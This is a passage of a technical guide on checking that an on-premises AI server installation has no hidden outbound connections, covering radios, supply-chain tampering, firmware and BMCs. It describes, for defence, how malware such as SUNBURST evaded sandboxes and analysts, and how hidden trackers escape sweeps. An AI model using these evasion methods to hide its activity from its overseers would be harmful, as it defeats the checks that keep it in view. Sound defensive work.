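# Checking that an offline AI system has no hidden network connections

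## What the claim "this system is offline" covers

An offline AI system is a model that an organisation runs on its own computers, without a connection to the internet or to the model's supplier. Organisations choose this arrangement when the text they give the model, such as patient files, legal drafts or source code, must not leave the building. Often they have only the supplier's word that the system makes no outside connections. Checking this means looking for callbacks, which are connections that a system opens by itself to an outside party, whether regularly, once, or when some condition is met. Some callbacks are part of a product's ordinary design and appear in its manual, while others are deliberately hidden.

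Suppliers use "offline" loosely. In its strictest sense, it means air-gapped. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines an air-gapped computer as one that is physically separate and cannot connect to other devices by wire or wirelessly. IBM's *What is an air gap?* extends the term to "logical" and "cloud" separation, and rates both as less secure than physical separation. GitLab, which sells software development tools, publishes instructions for running its AI assistant in an "offline environment", meaning on servers with no access to the public internet. The same instructions also apply to sites with "limited connectivity or restrictive firewall policies", which do have a path out. Here, "air gap" has its strict meaning of no wired or wireless path between the system and outside networks.

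### An example delivery

Suppose a buyer receives eight servers, a 1 TB model package, an inference engine and a web interface, all of kinds that anyone can order.

The model package is everything delivered as "the model". Nearly all of the 1 TB is weights, the numbers produced by training that determine the model's outputs. At one byte each, that is about a trillion weights. The package also holds configuration files, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on), a chat template (which arranges a conversation into one continuous text) and sometimes program code. The inference engine is the program that loads the weights and runs the model. GitLab's list of items to carry in gives the compressed size of vLLM, a widely used engine, as about 9 GiB. The web interface is the page where staff type their questions.

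A model of this size can run on fewer than eight servers, but heavy use can require several. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, instructions for running a model with 2.8 trillion weights, specifies at least eight of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, and more than one server for production traffic.

The servers in this example are DGX B300s, made by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each has eight GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic, with 2.3 TB of memory between them. A single server could therefore hold the whole model, and the other seven would serve more users. Each server has 14 network sockets: eight for the network that links the GPUs, four on two cards for storage and management traffic, one for ordinary Ethernet, and one for the baseboard management controller (BMC). The eight servers in the delivery have 112 sockets in total.

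| Way out | In the example delivery |
|---|---|
| Network ports | 104 sockets, 13 on each server |
| Management ports | 8 sockets, one for each server's BMC |
| Radios | None on the specification sheet |
| Removable media | USB sockets, and 80 internal drives that can leave for repair |
| A user's browser | Every workstation that opens the web interface |

The BMC is a small separate computer on the mainboard with its own network access. Administrators use it to manage the server remotely. On the DGX B300, they can control the server's screen, keyboard and mouse and attach remote storage. The BMC also runs while the server is on standby, so a machine that looks switched off may still have a working computer on the network. The two cards for storage and management traffic have their own BMCs.

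Removable media include more than memory sticks. NVIDIA's *Connecting to DGX B200*, the manual for a sister model, describes USB sockets that accept a keyboard, and such sockets will generally also accept a drive. A failed disk returned to the supplier also carries its data off the site.

People often overlook the browser as a way for data to leave the system. The web interface runs on the isolated servers, but its pages open on a user's workstation, which may well have internet access. If a page includes an image from an outside server, the browser fetches it, and the requested address can contain part of the conversation. Data can then leave even though the servers themselves have sent nothing beyond the local network.

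Manufacturers design these servers for a connected site. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for large installations, includes an uplink from the cluster's management services to outside software registries and code repositories. It also puts ordinary management traffic and BMC traffic on the same Ethernet equipment and separates them by configuration. IBM's term for this kind of separation is "logical", and a mistake in the switch settings can undo it.

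### What a callback needs

A callback succeeds only when three things are present together: something that starts the sending, something able to transmit, and a path to the outside.

In GitLab's product, a missing network path can be the only thing preventing an outside connection. Its gateway, the program that passes users' requests to the model, tries to reach GitLab's customer portal unless an administrator points two settings at a local address. On an isolated network, the program and the network card are still present, but the attempts fail and delay each request by 20 seconds. Correcting the settings stops the attempts as well.

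Weights on a disk cannot transmit data by themselves. They are numbers that the inference engine multiplies, so anything they cause to leave the machine has to go through the engine, a tool attached to it, or a person who reads the output. An ordinary request can cause the engine to connect to an outside server. For example, the instructions for Kimi K3 include a sample request, addressed to the local machine, that asks the model to read the text in a picture stored on an outside web server. The engine has to fetch the picture to answer.

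Of the three ingredients, the path is the one the buyer controls most. NVIDIA ships the DGX B300 without network cables, so the buyer installs every wired path out of the server. The buyer doesn't have the same control over a hidden device with its own radio, which can use the public mobile network as its path and would keep working with all 112 sockets unplugged.

### Three strengths of claim

"The system is offline" can stand for any of three statements, and they need different evidence.

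The weakest version of the claim is that the system sent nothing while someone watched. A recording of network traffic supports this only for the period and channels it covered.

A stronger claim is absence, meaning that the system contains nothing able to send data. To establish this, a buyer would have to account for every chip, every program and every piece of firmware (software stored in a hardware component that runs below or beside the operating system). That is a lot to inspect, since the DGX B300 comes with an operating system, GPU drivers, health-monitoring programs and Docker, a tool for running packaged software, already installed. In practice, inspection supports absence only for particular parts. For example, a buyer can say that the model package holds no executable code and still know little about the network cards.

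Containment is the strongest claim. It means that no data can leave the system, whatever code the system runs. The evidence for it lies mostly outside the delivered equipment, in the cabling, the walls of the room, the workstations that open the web interface, and the rules for drives and visitors. Containment therefore does not depend on having found everything inside the machines, and it can hold even if they are full of hostile code. The claim stops being true as soon as someone connects a laptop to the wrong switch, whereas a finding of absence holds until the next update or repair.

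### Four sources of unwanted connections

The most common source of hidden connections is vendor telemetry, which is usage, health or error data that software or hardware sends to its maker. Some inference engines send it by default. The vendor usually documents it and provides a setting to turn it off, but the buyer's staff may not read that documentation. GitLab's portal check is similar.

A vendor could also conceal a connection. Its network traffic may look the same as telemetry, and the difference is whether the vendor disclosed it. This case is difficult for the buyer because the concealed function arrives inside genuine files from the actual supplier.

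The remaining two sources are outsiders, or insiders acting without the vendor's approval, who alter the product during manufacture or in transit. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, counts tampering and the "insertion of unexpected software and hardware" among the supply chain risks for computing devices.

Someone can add a transmitter to an AI server between the factory and the buyer. According to Reuters reporting in Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments that they suspected were heading illegally to China. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, but two people in the supply chain described a 2024 case in which small devices were inside the Dell servers, and a third said they had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers from servers. All three spoke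 anonymously, and Reuters could not establish how often the practice occurs. Nusca (2025), in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, adds that it is unclear who installs the devices, or where. NVIDIA told Reuters that it does not put secret trackers in its products. The trackers report a shipment's location, and nothing in the reporting suggests that any of them could read a server's data.

The best-documented example of tampering at manufacture comes from ordinary business software. In 2020, investigators found a backdoor, which they named SUNBURST, in SolarWinds' network-monitoring product Orion. According to Google Cloud, the attackers reached their victims through Orion's own updates, and the altered component carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature.

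A buyer can detect a changed file by checking its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if any bit of the file changes. To add a digital signature, the supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly that file. Hashes and signatures catch changes made between the supplier and the buyer, provided that the buyer got the hash or the public key from a source the tamperer did not control. They cannot detect a function that the vendor put there deliberately, and they could not detect SUNBURST, because SolarWinds signed the file after the attackers had altered it.

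### Why silence is weak evidence

The obvious test is to switch the system on, record its traffic for a while and check for outbound connection attempts. If there are none, the strength of that evidence depends on how often a callback would occur.

Suppose the system does contain one, and that it fires at random, on average once every T days, with the same chance on each day. Divide a watch of t days into n short slices. The chance that nothing happens in one slice is 1 − t/(nT), and the chance that nothing happens in any of them is that number raised to the power n. As the slices get shorter this approaches

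P(no callback seen) = exp(−t/T).

If the mean interval between callbacks is 30 days, a 7-day watch has a 79% chance of missing the callback, and a 90-day watch has a 5% chance. Reducing the chance to 1% takes 138 days. A buyer who began with a 10% suspicion that the system contains such a callback should lower it only to about 8% after a quiet week, but to about half a percent after 90 quiet days.

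These numbers depend on the assumptions. A one-week watch still misses a callback that fires exactly every 30 days 77% of the time, but a 30-day watch always catches it. If all eight servers carry the same random callback and fire independently, a week of watching all eight misses only 15% of the time. That gain disappears if only one server carries the callback, or if all eight wait for the same event.

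Ordinary telemetry is usually frequent and unconcealed, so seeing none during a fairly short watch is good evidence that there is none. The formula fails for dormant code, which stays inactive until a date, command, signal or other condition triggers it. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages for Microsoft's .NET programming platform that were published in 2023 and 2024 with trigger dates in 2027 and 2028. Someone who tested such a package in 2024 could have watched it for two years and seen nothing. After its trigger date, a package crashes the host program on one database query in five. These payloads make no network connections, but the same few lines of date-checking code could also trigger a callback.

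An outside command is as effective a trigger as a date. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) analysed SUNBURST's code in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* and found that it combined several conditions. It did nothing until 12 to 14 days after the last change to its own file. It stopped if the machine was not on a corporate Windows domain, or if the domain's name contained a string such as "test" or "lab.local", and it paused if it found certain analysis tools running. After these checks, it sent periodic address lookups and waited for a reply that would make it stay passive, become active or shut down for good. Its later messages imitated SolarWinds' own telemetry. Eckels and colleagues believe the checks helped it escape detection for seven months.

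SUNBURST also checked for internet access before contacting its operators. It looked up a SolarWinds address, and if the lookup failed, it stopped and tried again at a random later time. On an isolated test network, it would never have reached the point of contacting them. An observer could have seen the failed lookups, but they named the vendor's own server and would have looked like telemetry. Isolation protects the buyer, but it also removes the condition under which the hidden function would be visible, so a quiet result on an isolated network is weak evidence of how the same machine would behave once connected.

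### The order of the checks

The checks start at the machine's lowest layer and work up, because each layer can falsify what the layer above it reports. A program that lists open network connections relies on the operating system, which relies on firmware. The US National Security Agency's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) describes firmware as running "outside the purview of the operating system". Recording the traffic on network cables also won't reveal a radio.

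The buyer first opens the machines and searches for radios, then inspects the firmware and the management controllers. Next, the buyer checks where the files came from and whether the model package contains code. The buyer runs the system only after these checks, on an isolated and monitored network, because running software lets any code hidden in it act on the machine. The last things to consider are GPUs that report their location to the manufacturer and the weights themselves, because the earlier checks do not resolve the concerns about them.

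Starting early also makes it easier to return devices that fail, because the servers are not yet in service. NSA advises buyers to test every device on delivery, to consider doing so on an isolated network, and to specify in the contract that a device that fails is defective and will be returned.

GitLab warns that the two usual tools for copying its software packages don't copy the digital signatures. The buyer therefore has to verify those signatures on the connected machine that downloads the files, before moving the files to the isolated side.

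## Opening the machines and searching for radios

In the first check, the buyer looks for hardware that could give a server its own path to the outside. A radio is the main concern because it does not need the buyer's network. The buyer follows a fixed order, and first controls physical access to the servers, examines the seals, compares the boards with a parts list and photographs, and X-rays anything still unexplained. The buyer then removes any radio declared in the documents, and finally listens for transmissions.

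### Custody and seals

Custody means that the buyer knows who held the servers at each point between the factory and the server room, and can tell whether anyone opened them on the way. Control SR-9 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the online catalogue CSC-ESA reproduces, requires a tamper protection programme. According to its explanatory note, strong identification combined with tamper resistance or detection is essential while components are in distribution.

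Typically, the supplier closes each crate with numbered seals and sends the numbers to the buyer separately from the shipment. When the crates arrive, two staff members check the seals against those numbers, photograph every side of the packaging and sign a log. The servers then stay in a locked room, and everyone who enters signs the same log.

If the seals are intact, probably nobody opened the crate after the supplier closed it. But the equipment could have been altered at the factory before the crate was sealed, and someone who can copy a seal convincingly can open the crate and close it again. NIST therefore has a second control, SR-10, for inspecting the equipment itself. *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, on myctrl.tools, lists signs that should prompt an inspection, including a change in the packaging, the specifications, the factory's location or the company that sells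 the part. In the supply-chain version of the control, also on myctrl.tools, NIST advises enterprises to inspect products before use and periodically afterwards, and to write the inspections into their contracts. The later inspections matter because repairs bring in new parts.

The trackers that US authorities reportedly hid in AI server shipments give some idea of what to look for in a crate. Nation Thailand describes small hidden devices and larger trackers on the shipping boxes, some about the size of a smartphone.

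The evidence for the practice is anonymous but fairly good. It comes from seven people, two with direct knowledge and five in the server supply chain. No company confirmed it. Dell said it was not aware of such a government initiative, and Super Micro, another server manufacturer, declined to comment on tracking. AMD, which makes some of the chips, did not answer. All these accounts come from one news report.

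An ordinary buyer is an unlikely target of these investigations, but a hostile party with the same access to a shipment could use the same method. (Chips that report their own location are a separate matter, because nobody has to add anything to the server.)

The buyer can easily keep trackers in the packaging out of the secure area by unpacking the servers outside it and never bringing in the crates, foam or pallets. To find a tracker inside a server, the buyer has to open the server.

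### Comparing the parts with a list

Software can do the first comparison. NSA recommends that buyers require a platform certificate, a signed file that the manufacturer creates while building the device. The certificate lists the device's manufacturer, model, serial number and internal components. On delivery, the buyer runs a program that checks the signature and compares the list with the parts it detects. A reseller who changes the hardware, for example by adding memory, should issue a supplementary certificate for the change. Some manufacturers include the certificate as standard and others sell it as an option, so the buyer has to ask for it in the order.

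NIST built and tested a complete system of this kind with several manufacturers. The servers were Dell's PowerEdge R650 and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's ProLiant DL360 Gen 10. NIST used each manufacturer's own verification program alongside other tools, including NSA's.

The method depends on information that the vendor has stored in the device, and it covers only parts, such as drives and network cards, that return their model and serial number when a program requests them. A tracker that has its own battery or takes only power from the board has no data connection to the server, so the program can't detect it. A server could therefore pass the certificate check with a transmitter taped under its lid. The check is much better at detecting a swapped network card or drive.

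Finding a part that does not identify itself requires a visual inspection. A technician removes the lid and air ducts, photographs both sides of every board they can reach, and compares the photos with a reference, such as the manufacturer's service manual. A better reference is another server of the same model bought through a different reseller, since the same person is less likely to have altered both.

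The technician looks for wires or solder joints that seem handmade, chips where the reference board has none, batteries, SIM card holders and antennas. An antenna can be a short wire, a small ceramic block or a zigzag of copper printed on the board. Many of the differences will be innocent, because manufacturers substitute equivalent parts between production runs, and the buyer has to ask the manufacturer to explain each one. The technician can also compare the eight servers in the example delivery with each other, which can reveal changes to one or two of them but not the same change made to all eight.

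X-rays show what photographs cannot, such as the inside of a sealed power supply or a part buried between the layers of a circuit board. X-ray inspection is slow and needs trained people, so a buyer will normally reserve it for parts that the photographs don't explain. SAE International's AS6171, a set of test methods for finding counterfeit electronic parts, includes one for X-ray inspection. X-ray inspection also needs a known good part for comparison, and thick copper heat sinks can hide what lies beneath them. An X-ray shows a chip's shape and connections but not what its circuits do, so a malicious chip with the right outline can pass.

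The best-known claim about hardware of this kind has never been proved. In October 2018 Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for Super Micro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon. They relied on 17 unnamed sources. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm hired by Super Micro tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published another report in 2021.

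Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. That counts heavily against the story, because the reporters described a large number of them and an independent laboratory would need only one to settle the question, but it does not show that such an implant is impossible. Bloomberg described a chip that worked through the server's BMC and its network connection, so cutting the server off from outside networks would have left the chip unable to contact anyone.

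### Radios missing from the documents

A parts list is a useful reference only if it is complete, and a dispute about solar equipment shows how one can omit parts. Inverters convert the current from solar panels and batteries into the form the grid uses. Many have remote access for updates and maintenance, and power companies usually put a firewall between them and the manufacturer. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by TechCentral, that US experts had taken apart Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. Such devices could bypass the firewall.

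The Reuters report relied on two unnamed people. One of them also said that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Neither would name the manufacturers or say how many devices had been found, and Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called the distortion and smearing of China's achievements.

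The US Department of Energy then had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. Groom, writing for Reuters in February 2026, described the department's unpublished report, which some energy companies had received. The laboratories found "no definitive evidence" that anyone had deliberately added malicious wireless functions. Two inverters differed from their documentation, and the department judged both differences unintentional.

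This is stronger evidence than the original story, because it comes from an identified institution that examined a roughly known number of devices. It doesn't fully rule out the story, because the department wrote about the inverters it had examined, and the accounts of its report don't cover the batteries.

The department also offered an ordinary explanation for radios missing from the documents. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), "as built" documents often cover only the communication features that are switched on. A manufacturer may use one board in several products and leave the radio inactive in some of them. The department therefore advised owners to check for themselves which communication features a device supports and to disable those they don't need. The trade group Green Power Denmark said a separate alarm in Denmark,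 over undocumented components in imported energy equipment, had no connection with the inverters.

US policy became stricter anyway when the communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List in July 2026. The listing bars new models from the authorisation they need for sale. The passages quoted in the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) concern the supply chain and the inverters' remote connectivity, which is a normal feature of the product. They do not rely on hidden radios, so the listing does not confirm the 2025 report. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters To The Covered List* describes a precedent the government cited, in which a manufacturer remotely disabled its own inverters in the US and several other countries after a commercial dispute.

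In August the regulator narrowed the listing to inverters meant to connect to the grid. Under the new definition in FCC (2026), an inverter counts if it contains a component for remote communication, wired or wireless, or if its maker designed it to accept one. A buyer opening a server can apply the same idea by recording every empty slot and unused antenna connector, because someone could later fit a radio there in a few minutes.

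### Removing the declared radios

The buyer next removes every Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cellular module that the documents list or the inspection found. The specification sheet for the DGX B300 lists no radio, so in the example delivery most of this work will be on the workstations and laptops used to open the web interface.

Under a US defence rule, a computer's radio must be removed or physically disabled before the computer handles classified information, unless the wireless system has a special certification (STIG Viewer, *Computers with an embedded wireless system must have the radio removed*, 2018). Covering the radio with tape or switching it off in software is not acceptable. The rule's stated reasons are that a user may turn the radio back on, deliberately or by accident, and that a radio that is nominally off may still transmit sound or electronic signals. NIST's general rule for US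 government systems is weaker, and calls for organisations to disable unneeded wireless functions before they issue the equipment (STIG Viewer, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*).

Removing the radio module is more secure than turning it off in settings, because a setting works only as long as the software enforces it. An update can reset it, and hostile code with enough control of the machine can turn the radio on while the settings page still shows it as off. No program can restore a module that has been removed, so an attacker would have to install a replacement in person.

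Many wireless modules are small plug-in cards that a technician can remove by undoing a screw and disconnecting the antenna leads. Others are chips soldered to the main board. Removing those takes skill and may void the warranty, so ordering machines built without radios is cheaper. After removing a radio, the technician restarts the machine and confirms that the radio no longer appears in the operating system's list of devices.

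*Wireless Network Interface Card (NIC) has been Removed* (2024), from the US military's Joint Base San Antonio, is a sheet of labels for computers whose wireless cards have been taken out. Each label has a line for the responsible security officer's signature, which makes one person answerable for the removal. The label also helps a later inspector notice when a repaired machine has come back with a new wireless card.

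### How many servers to open

A buyer with eight servers can open all of them. At a larger site, the buyer may open only a sample, and the chance of finding an altered server then depends on how many were altered.

Suppose a delivery of 64 servers contains six altered ones, and the buyer opens eight at random. The first server opened is unaltered with probability 58/64. If it is, 57 of the remaining 63 are unaltered, so the next probability is 57/63, and so on through eight servers:

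P(no altered server found) = 58/64 × 57/63 × ... × 51/57 ≈ 0.43

The buyer therefore finds at least one altered server 57% of the time. If only one of the 64 servers is altered, the chance is 8/64, or 12.5%. For a 95% chance of finding an altered server, the buyer would need to open 25 servers in the first case and 61 in the second.

The defence rule on radios suggests inspecting about 10% of computers, starting with laptops. Inspecting six of 64 servers, roughly that share, would give a 46% chance of finding at least one altered server if six had been altered. A sample of this size works well for revealing careless practice across a whole site, such as staff leaving wireless cards in, but poorly for finding a single server that someone altered on purpose.

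All of these figures assume that technicians recognise an alteration when they see it. If they notice only seven in ten alterations, the 12.5% chance falls to about 9%. The sample also has to be random, and the buyer should choose it after delivery so that nobody in the supply chain can know which servers will stay closed. The buyer should also open any server with a damaged seal or unusual packaging. NSA treats random sampling as a temporary measure until the buyer has automated the acceptance test. A sensible combination is to compare the platform certificate on every server and open as many servers as time allows.

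The same reasoning limits what the Department of Energy's inspection can show. If a share p of all inverters contained a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would include none of them with probability (1 − p)^30, which is 5% when p is about 9.5%. So even if the sample were random and the inspection missed nothing, finding no malicious radios in 30 inverters would show, with 95% confidence, only that no more than about one inverter in ten had one.

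### Listening with a spectrum analyser

A radio sweep can find a transmitter that the visual inspection missed. US agencies call such searches technical surveillance countermeasures, and Intelligence Community Directive 702 sets the intelligence agencies' policy for them.

The main instrument is a spectrum analyser, a radio receiver that measures the power arriving at each frequency. Its antenna picks up the whole range at once, and a filter lets the instrument measure one narrow slice of frequencies after another until it has covered them all. The screen shows power against frequency, and a transmitter appears as a peak.

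Engineers measure these powers in dBm, decibels relative to one milliwatt. Each step of 10 dB is a factor of ten. A typical cellular modem transmits at up to 23 dBm, or about 200 milliwatts. In free space, with simple antennas at both ends, the signal weakens over a distance d by

loss in dB = 20 log₁₀(4πd/λ),

where λ is the wavelength. At 1,800 MHz the wavelength is 0.167 m, so the loss over 3 m is about 47 dB and the signal arrives at 23 − 47 = −24 dBm.

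A spectrum analyser can easily detect this signal. At room temperature, the unavoidable electrical noise in a slice 100 kHz wide is about −124 dBm, and the analyser's own circuits might raise this to about −100 dBm. A modem may spread its signal over 10 MHz, which leaves a hundredth of the power in each slice, or −44 dBm. If the server's metal case weakens the signal by another 30 dB, it is still 26 dB above the noise, a factor of 400.

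This calculation assumes full power. A modem with good reception reduces its power to save energy, and the 4G standard allows it to drop to −40 dBm. At that level the signal would disappear into the noise at 3 m, even without the metal case. A modem inside a steel rack is likely to have poor reception and therefore transmit strongly, but the searcher should not count on it. Moving the antenna from 3 m away to 10 cm away gains roughly 30 dB, so a careful sweep includes a slow pass around every server.

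Other people's radios cause more trouble than weak signals. A visitor's phone gives off signals much like those of a hidden modem, so everyone leaves their phones outside. The searcher then records the background signals before the servers come into the room and compares them with readings taken afterwards. Recording the background with the servers in the room but switched off is not enough, because a tracker with its own battery would appear in both recordings and the comparison would miss it. When a new peak appears, the searcher walks in the direction that makes it stronger. The signal rises by about 6 dB each time the distance to the source halves.

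The frequency range has to cover every likely kind of radio. Many low-power trackers transmit below 1 GHz, and the newest Wi-Fi equipment goes up to about 7.1 GHz, so an analyser that stops at 3 GHz would miss much of the range. However, a wider range takes longer to sweep. By a common rule of thumb, covering 6 GHz in slices of 100 kHz takes about 1.5 seconds. A burst that lasts a tenth of a second has only about a 7% chance of being on the air when the filter reaches its frequency. Restricting the sweep to the 75 MHz on which phones transmit in the 1,800 MHz band cuts the time to about 19 milliseconds, which is short enough to catch every such burst in that band. More expensive "real-time" analysers partly avoid this problem by measuring a wide band continuously.

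### Transmitters that are silent most of the time

Even with an ideal receiver, the sweep has to be running when the device transmits. If a tracker sends one short burst a day, at a fixed hour the searcher doesn't know, an 8-hour sweep has a one-in-three chance of including it. If the tracker sends one burst a week, the chance is 8 hours out of 168, or about 5%.

| Length of sweep | One burst a day | One burst a week | One burst every 30 days |
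|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 14% | 3% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% | 23% |

If the bursts come at random times, the formula for missed callbacks applies, and some of the chances of detection are slightly lower. For example, an 8-hour sweep has a 28% chance of catching a burst from a device that sends one a day on average. Sweeps during office hours will always miss a device that sends only at three in the morning.

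A single search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that no radio is transmitting all the time, but only weak evidence that there is no tracker. Leaving a receiver in the room for weeks to record anything above the background helps, though someone has to spend time explaining the false alarms. The receiver will still miss a dormant device that waits for a command, or one that transmits only when it detects movement. To save energy, a battery-powered tracker might transmit only when moved, in which case it would not transmit while the server stayed bolted into a rack.

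Another instrument, the non-linear junction detector, can find electronics that are not transmitting, even when they are switched off or their battery is dead. It sends out a radio wave at one frequency and listens at multiples of that frequency. In plain metal the current is proportional to the voltage, so whatever comes back has the original frequency. In a semiconductor it is not proportional, and part of the current follows the square of the voltage. Since

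cos²(2πft) = ½ + ½ cos(2π · 2f · t),

some of the energy comes back at twice the original frequency. A detector that transmits at 2.4 GHz would listen at 4.8 GHz. Corroded metal joints also return multiples, usually more strongly at three times the frequency, and comparing the two readings helps the operator tell a rusty nail from a circuit.

The detector is useful wherever there should be no electronics. It can find a tracker inside foam, a wooden pallet, a chair or a door frame. The searcher should remove the server before testing its packaging, or the server will set off the detector. The detector is useless on the server itself, because almost every part contains semiconductors. Each GPU in a DGX B300 has about 208 billion transistors, and the detector cannot pick out the response of one extra chip among them.

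### Testing inside a shielded enclosure

A shielded enclosure is a room or box with conductive walls that block radio signals in both directions. Background signals cannot get in, so anything the analyser picks up inside must come from the equipment under test. However, the enclosure also blocks signals from cell towers, so a cellular modem inside has nothing to respond to and may not transmit.

When a modem is switched on, it listens for a base station on the frequencies it supports before transmitting anything. When it finds one, it reads the station's broadcast information, including how and when a device may ask for a connection. Under 3GPP's *Access control*, part of the standards for mobile networks, each cell can broadcast which classes of subscribers may not attempt access. The modem sends its first short request only after reading this information. Inside a closed enclosure, it never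 receives a station's signal, so it keeps listening without transmitting. A sweep there could still detect a Bluetooth beacon or any other radio that transmits without being prompted, but finding nothing would not rule out a cellular modem.

The tester therefore puts a base-station emulator, a laboratory instrument that behaves like a mobile network's cell, in the enclosure with the server. The modem detects its signal and tries to register, and the analyser records the attempt. Registration will normally fail because the emulator doesn't have the secret key that matches the modem's SIM card, but the attempt is enough to reveal the modem. The enclosure also makes the test lawful in practice, because doing this in the open would interfere with public networks.

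A silent modem can still pass this test. The emulator has to imitate every network generation and frequency band the modem might use, and the modem may be set to look only for certain operators. A tracker that first waits for a satellite position also needs simulated satellite signals. The server must be running too, in case it powers the hidden device. A DGX B300 can draw more than 10 kW, so the enclosure needs filtered power lines and shielded air vents.

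Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo, ran a similar test on two electric buses. *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the company took them inside a mountain, where the rock kept out external signals. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air. Yutong also had access to the control system for that bus's battery and power supply through the mobile network and a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The buses' cameras had no internet connection.

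Yutong rejected this. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's position that remote control is "technically impossible" because nothing physically connects the communication unit to the steering, propulsion or brakes. Yutong also said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval. The Danish bus company Movia told AP what it had heard from advisers at the University of South-Eastern Norway, who had presented the findings at a conference. According to Movia, the advisers said that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, and that the problem applied to all vehicles and devices with such electronics, whatever their country of origin.

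The disagreement is partly about wording, because stopping a bus by interfering with its power supply is different from driving it remotely. Ruter told AP that nobody can operate the buses from a distance. The main dispute is whether the communication unit can affect propulsion at all, and the published statements don't settle it. Nobody disputes that the bus has a mobile connection to its manufacturer. Ruter found that this was the bus's only outside connection, which made the bus easy to isolate. Ruter has begun delaying incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus.

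A buyer can also keep the servers in a shielded room permanently, to contain signals from any radio the search missed. How much shielding this takes depends on the network outside. NB-IoT, a mobile standard for meters and trackers, is designed to work with a total loss of up to 164 dB between the device and the base station. At 1,800 MHz, a signal loses about 92 dB over 500 m of free space. A room that weakens signals by 60 dB brings the total to 152 dB, so a tracker inside might still connect to a base station at that distance. A room that weakens them by 100 dB brings the total to 192 dB, well beyond the limit. Buildings and terrain add further losses, but the buyer cannot rely on them. Computers also give off faint unintended signals that can carry information about their work, and organisations concerned about this use shielding and distance to guard against it.

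IEEE 299 is the standard method for measuring how well an enclosure blocks radio signals. The result applies only to the room in the condition it was tested, with the door shut. A worn door seal or an unfiltered cable through the wall can let signals through. The cable picks up a signal inside the room and radiates it outside.

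## Inspecting firmware and management controllers

A server without a radio can still send data through its wired network ports, and several of its parts can do so without the operating system. These parts run firmware, so the buyer needs to know what firmware each one contains and whether it matches the manufacturer's release.

### The parts that run firmware

A computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with programmable firmware, according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), the public draft of NIST's guidance on protecting firmware. NIST issued the final version as SP 800-193 (Regenscheid, 2018). In the example delivery, the eight servers have 64 GPUs, 80 drives and 24 BMCs, including those on the network cards.

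| Part | Can it reach a network without the operating system? |
|---|---|
| Mainboard boot firmware (BIOS or UEFI) | Yes, during start-up, if it supports starting from the network |
| BMC | Yes, whenever the server has power |
| Network cards | Yes, they connect directly to the cable |
| GPUs | Not directly, they need a network card or the BMC |
| Drives | No |
| Power supplies and fans | No |

Firmware can be a risk even in parts without a network connection. Regenscheid warns that an attacker could use altered drive firmware to compromise data or attack the rest of the machine. GPUs and network cards may also carry firmware that the main processor runs during start-up. Altered firmware in a network card is a more direct threat, because it could send data out or change traffic.

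### The baseboard management controller

The BMC needs the closest inspection because it has its own network connection and can also control the rest of the server. It usually runs a small version of Linux. According to documentation from the server manufacturer Supermicro, its BMCs can open connections by themselves to get a network address, register with a name server, send status reports to monitoring systems, check logins against a central directory and send email. An administrator can point several of these services at an outside server.

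Anyone who takes over the baseboard management controller (BMC) can usually take over the server. The firmware security company Binarly, in *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, describes a flaw that would give an attacker complete control of the BMC and, through it, access to the server's main operating system.

Someone who controls the BMC can sometimes reach the GPUs too. On NVIDIA's large GPU boards, another controller, the HGX Management Controller, supervises the GPUs. In March 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council passed on a warning that a BMC administrator could gain administrator access to this controller on Hopper-generation boards. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes the same kind of flaw in newer machines, including the B300 model in the example delivery. (A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed security flaw.) An attacker could use the flaw to run code or expose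 information, among other effects.

### When the BMC uses the ordinary network socket

Unplugging the cable from the BMC's own network port doesn't necessarily disconnect the BMC. Many servers let the BMC share an ordinary network port, and the network card then passes the BMC's traffic along a separate internal connection.

Thomas-Krenn's *Remote management Supermicro X12 and H12 Motherboards*, from a German server maker, describes three settings:

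- In "Dedicate" mode, the BMC uses its own socket.
- In "Share" mode, it uses the first ordinary socket, which then carries two hardware addresses, one for the server and one for the BMC.
- In "Failover" mode, it uses its own socket if that socket has a live connection, and otherwise the first ordinary one.

When failover is on, unplugging the management cable moves the BMC onto the network that carries users' requests. If that network has a path to the outside, the BMC now has one too.

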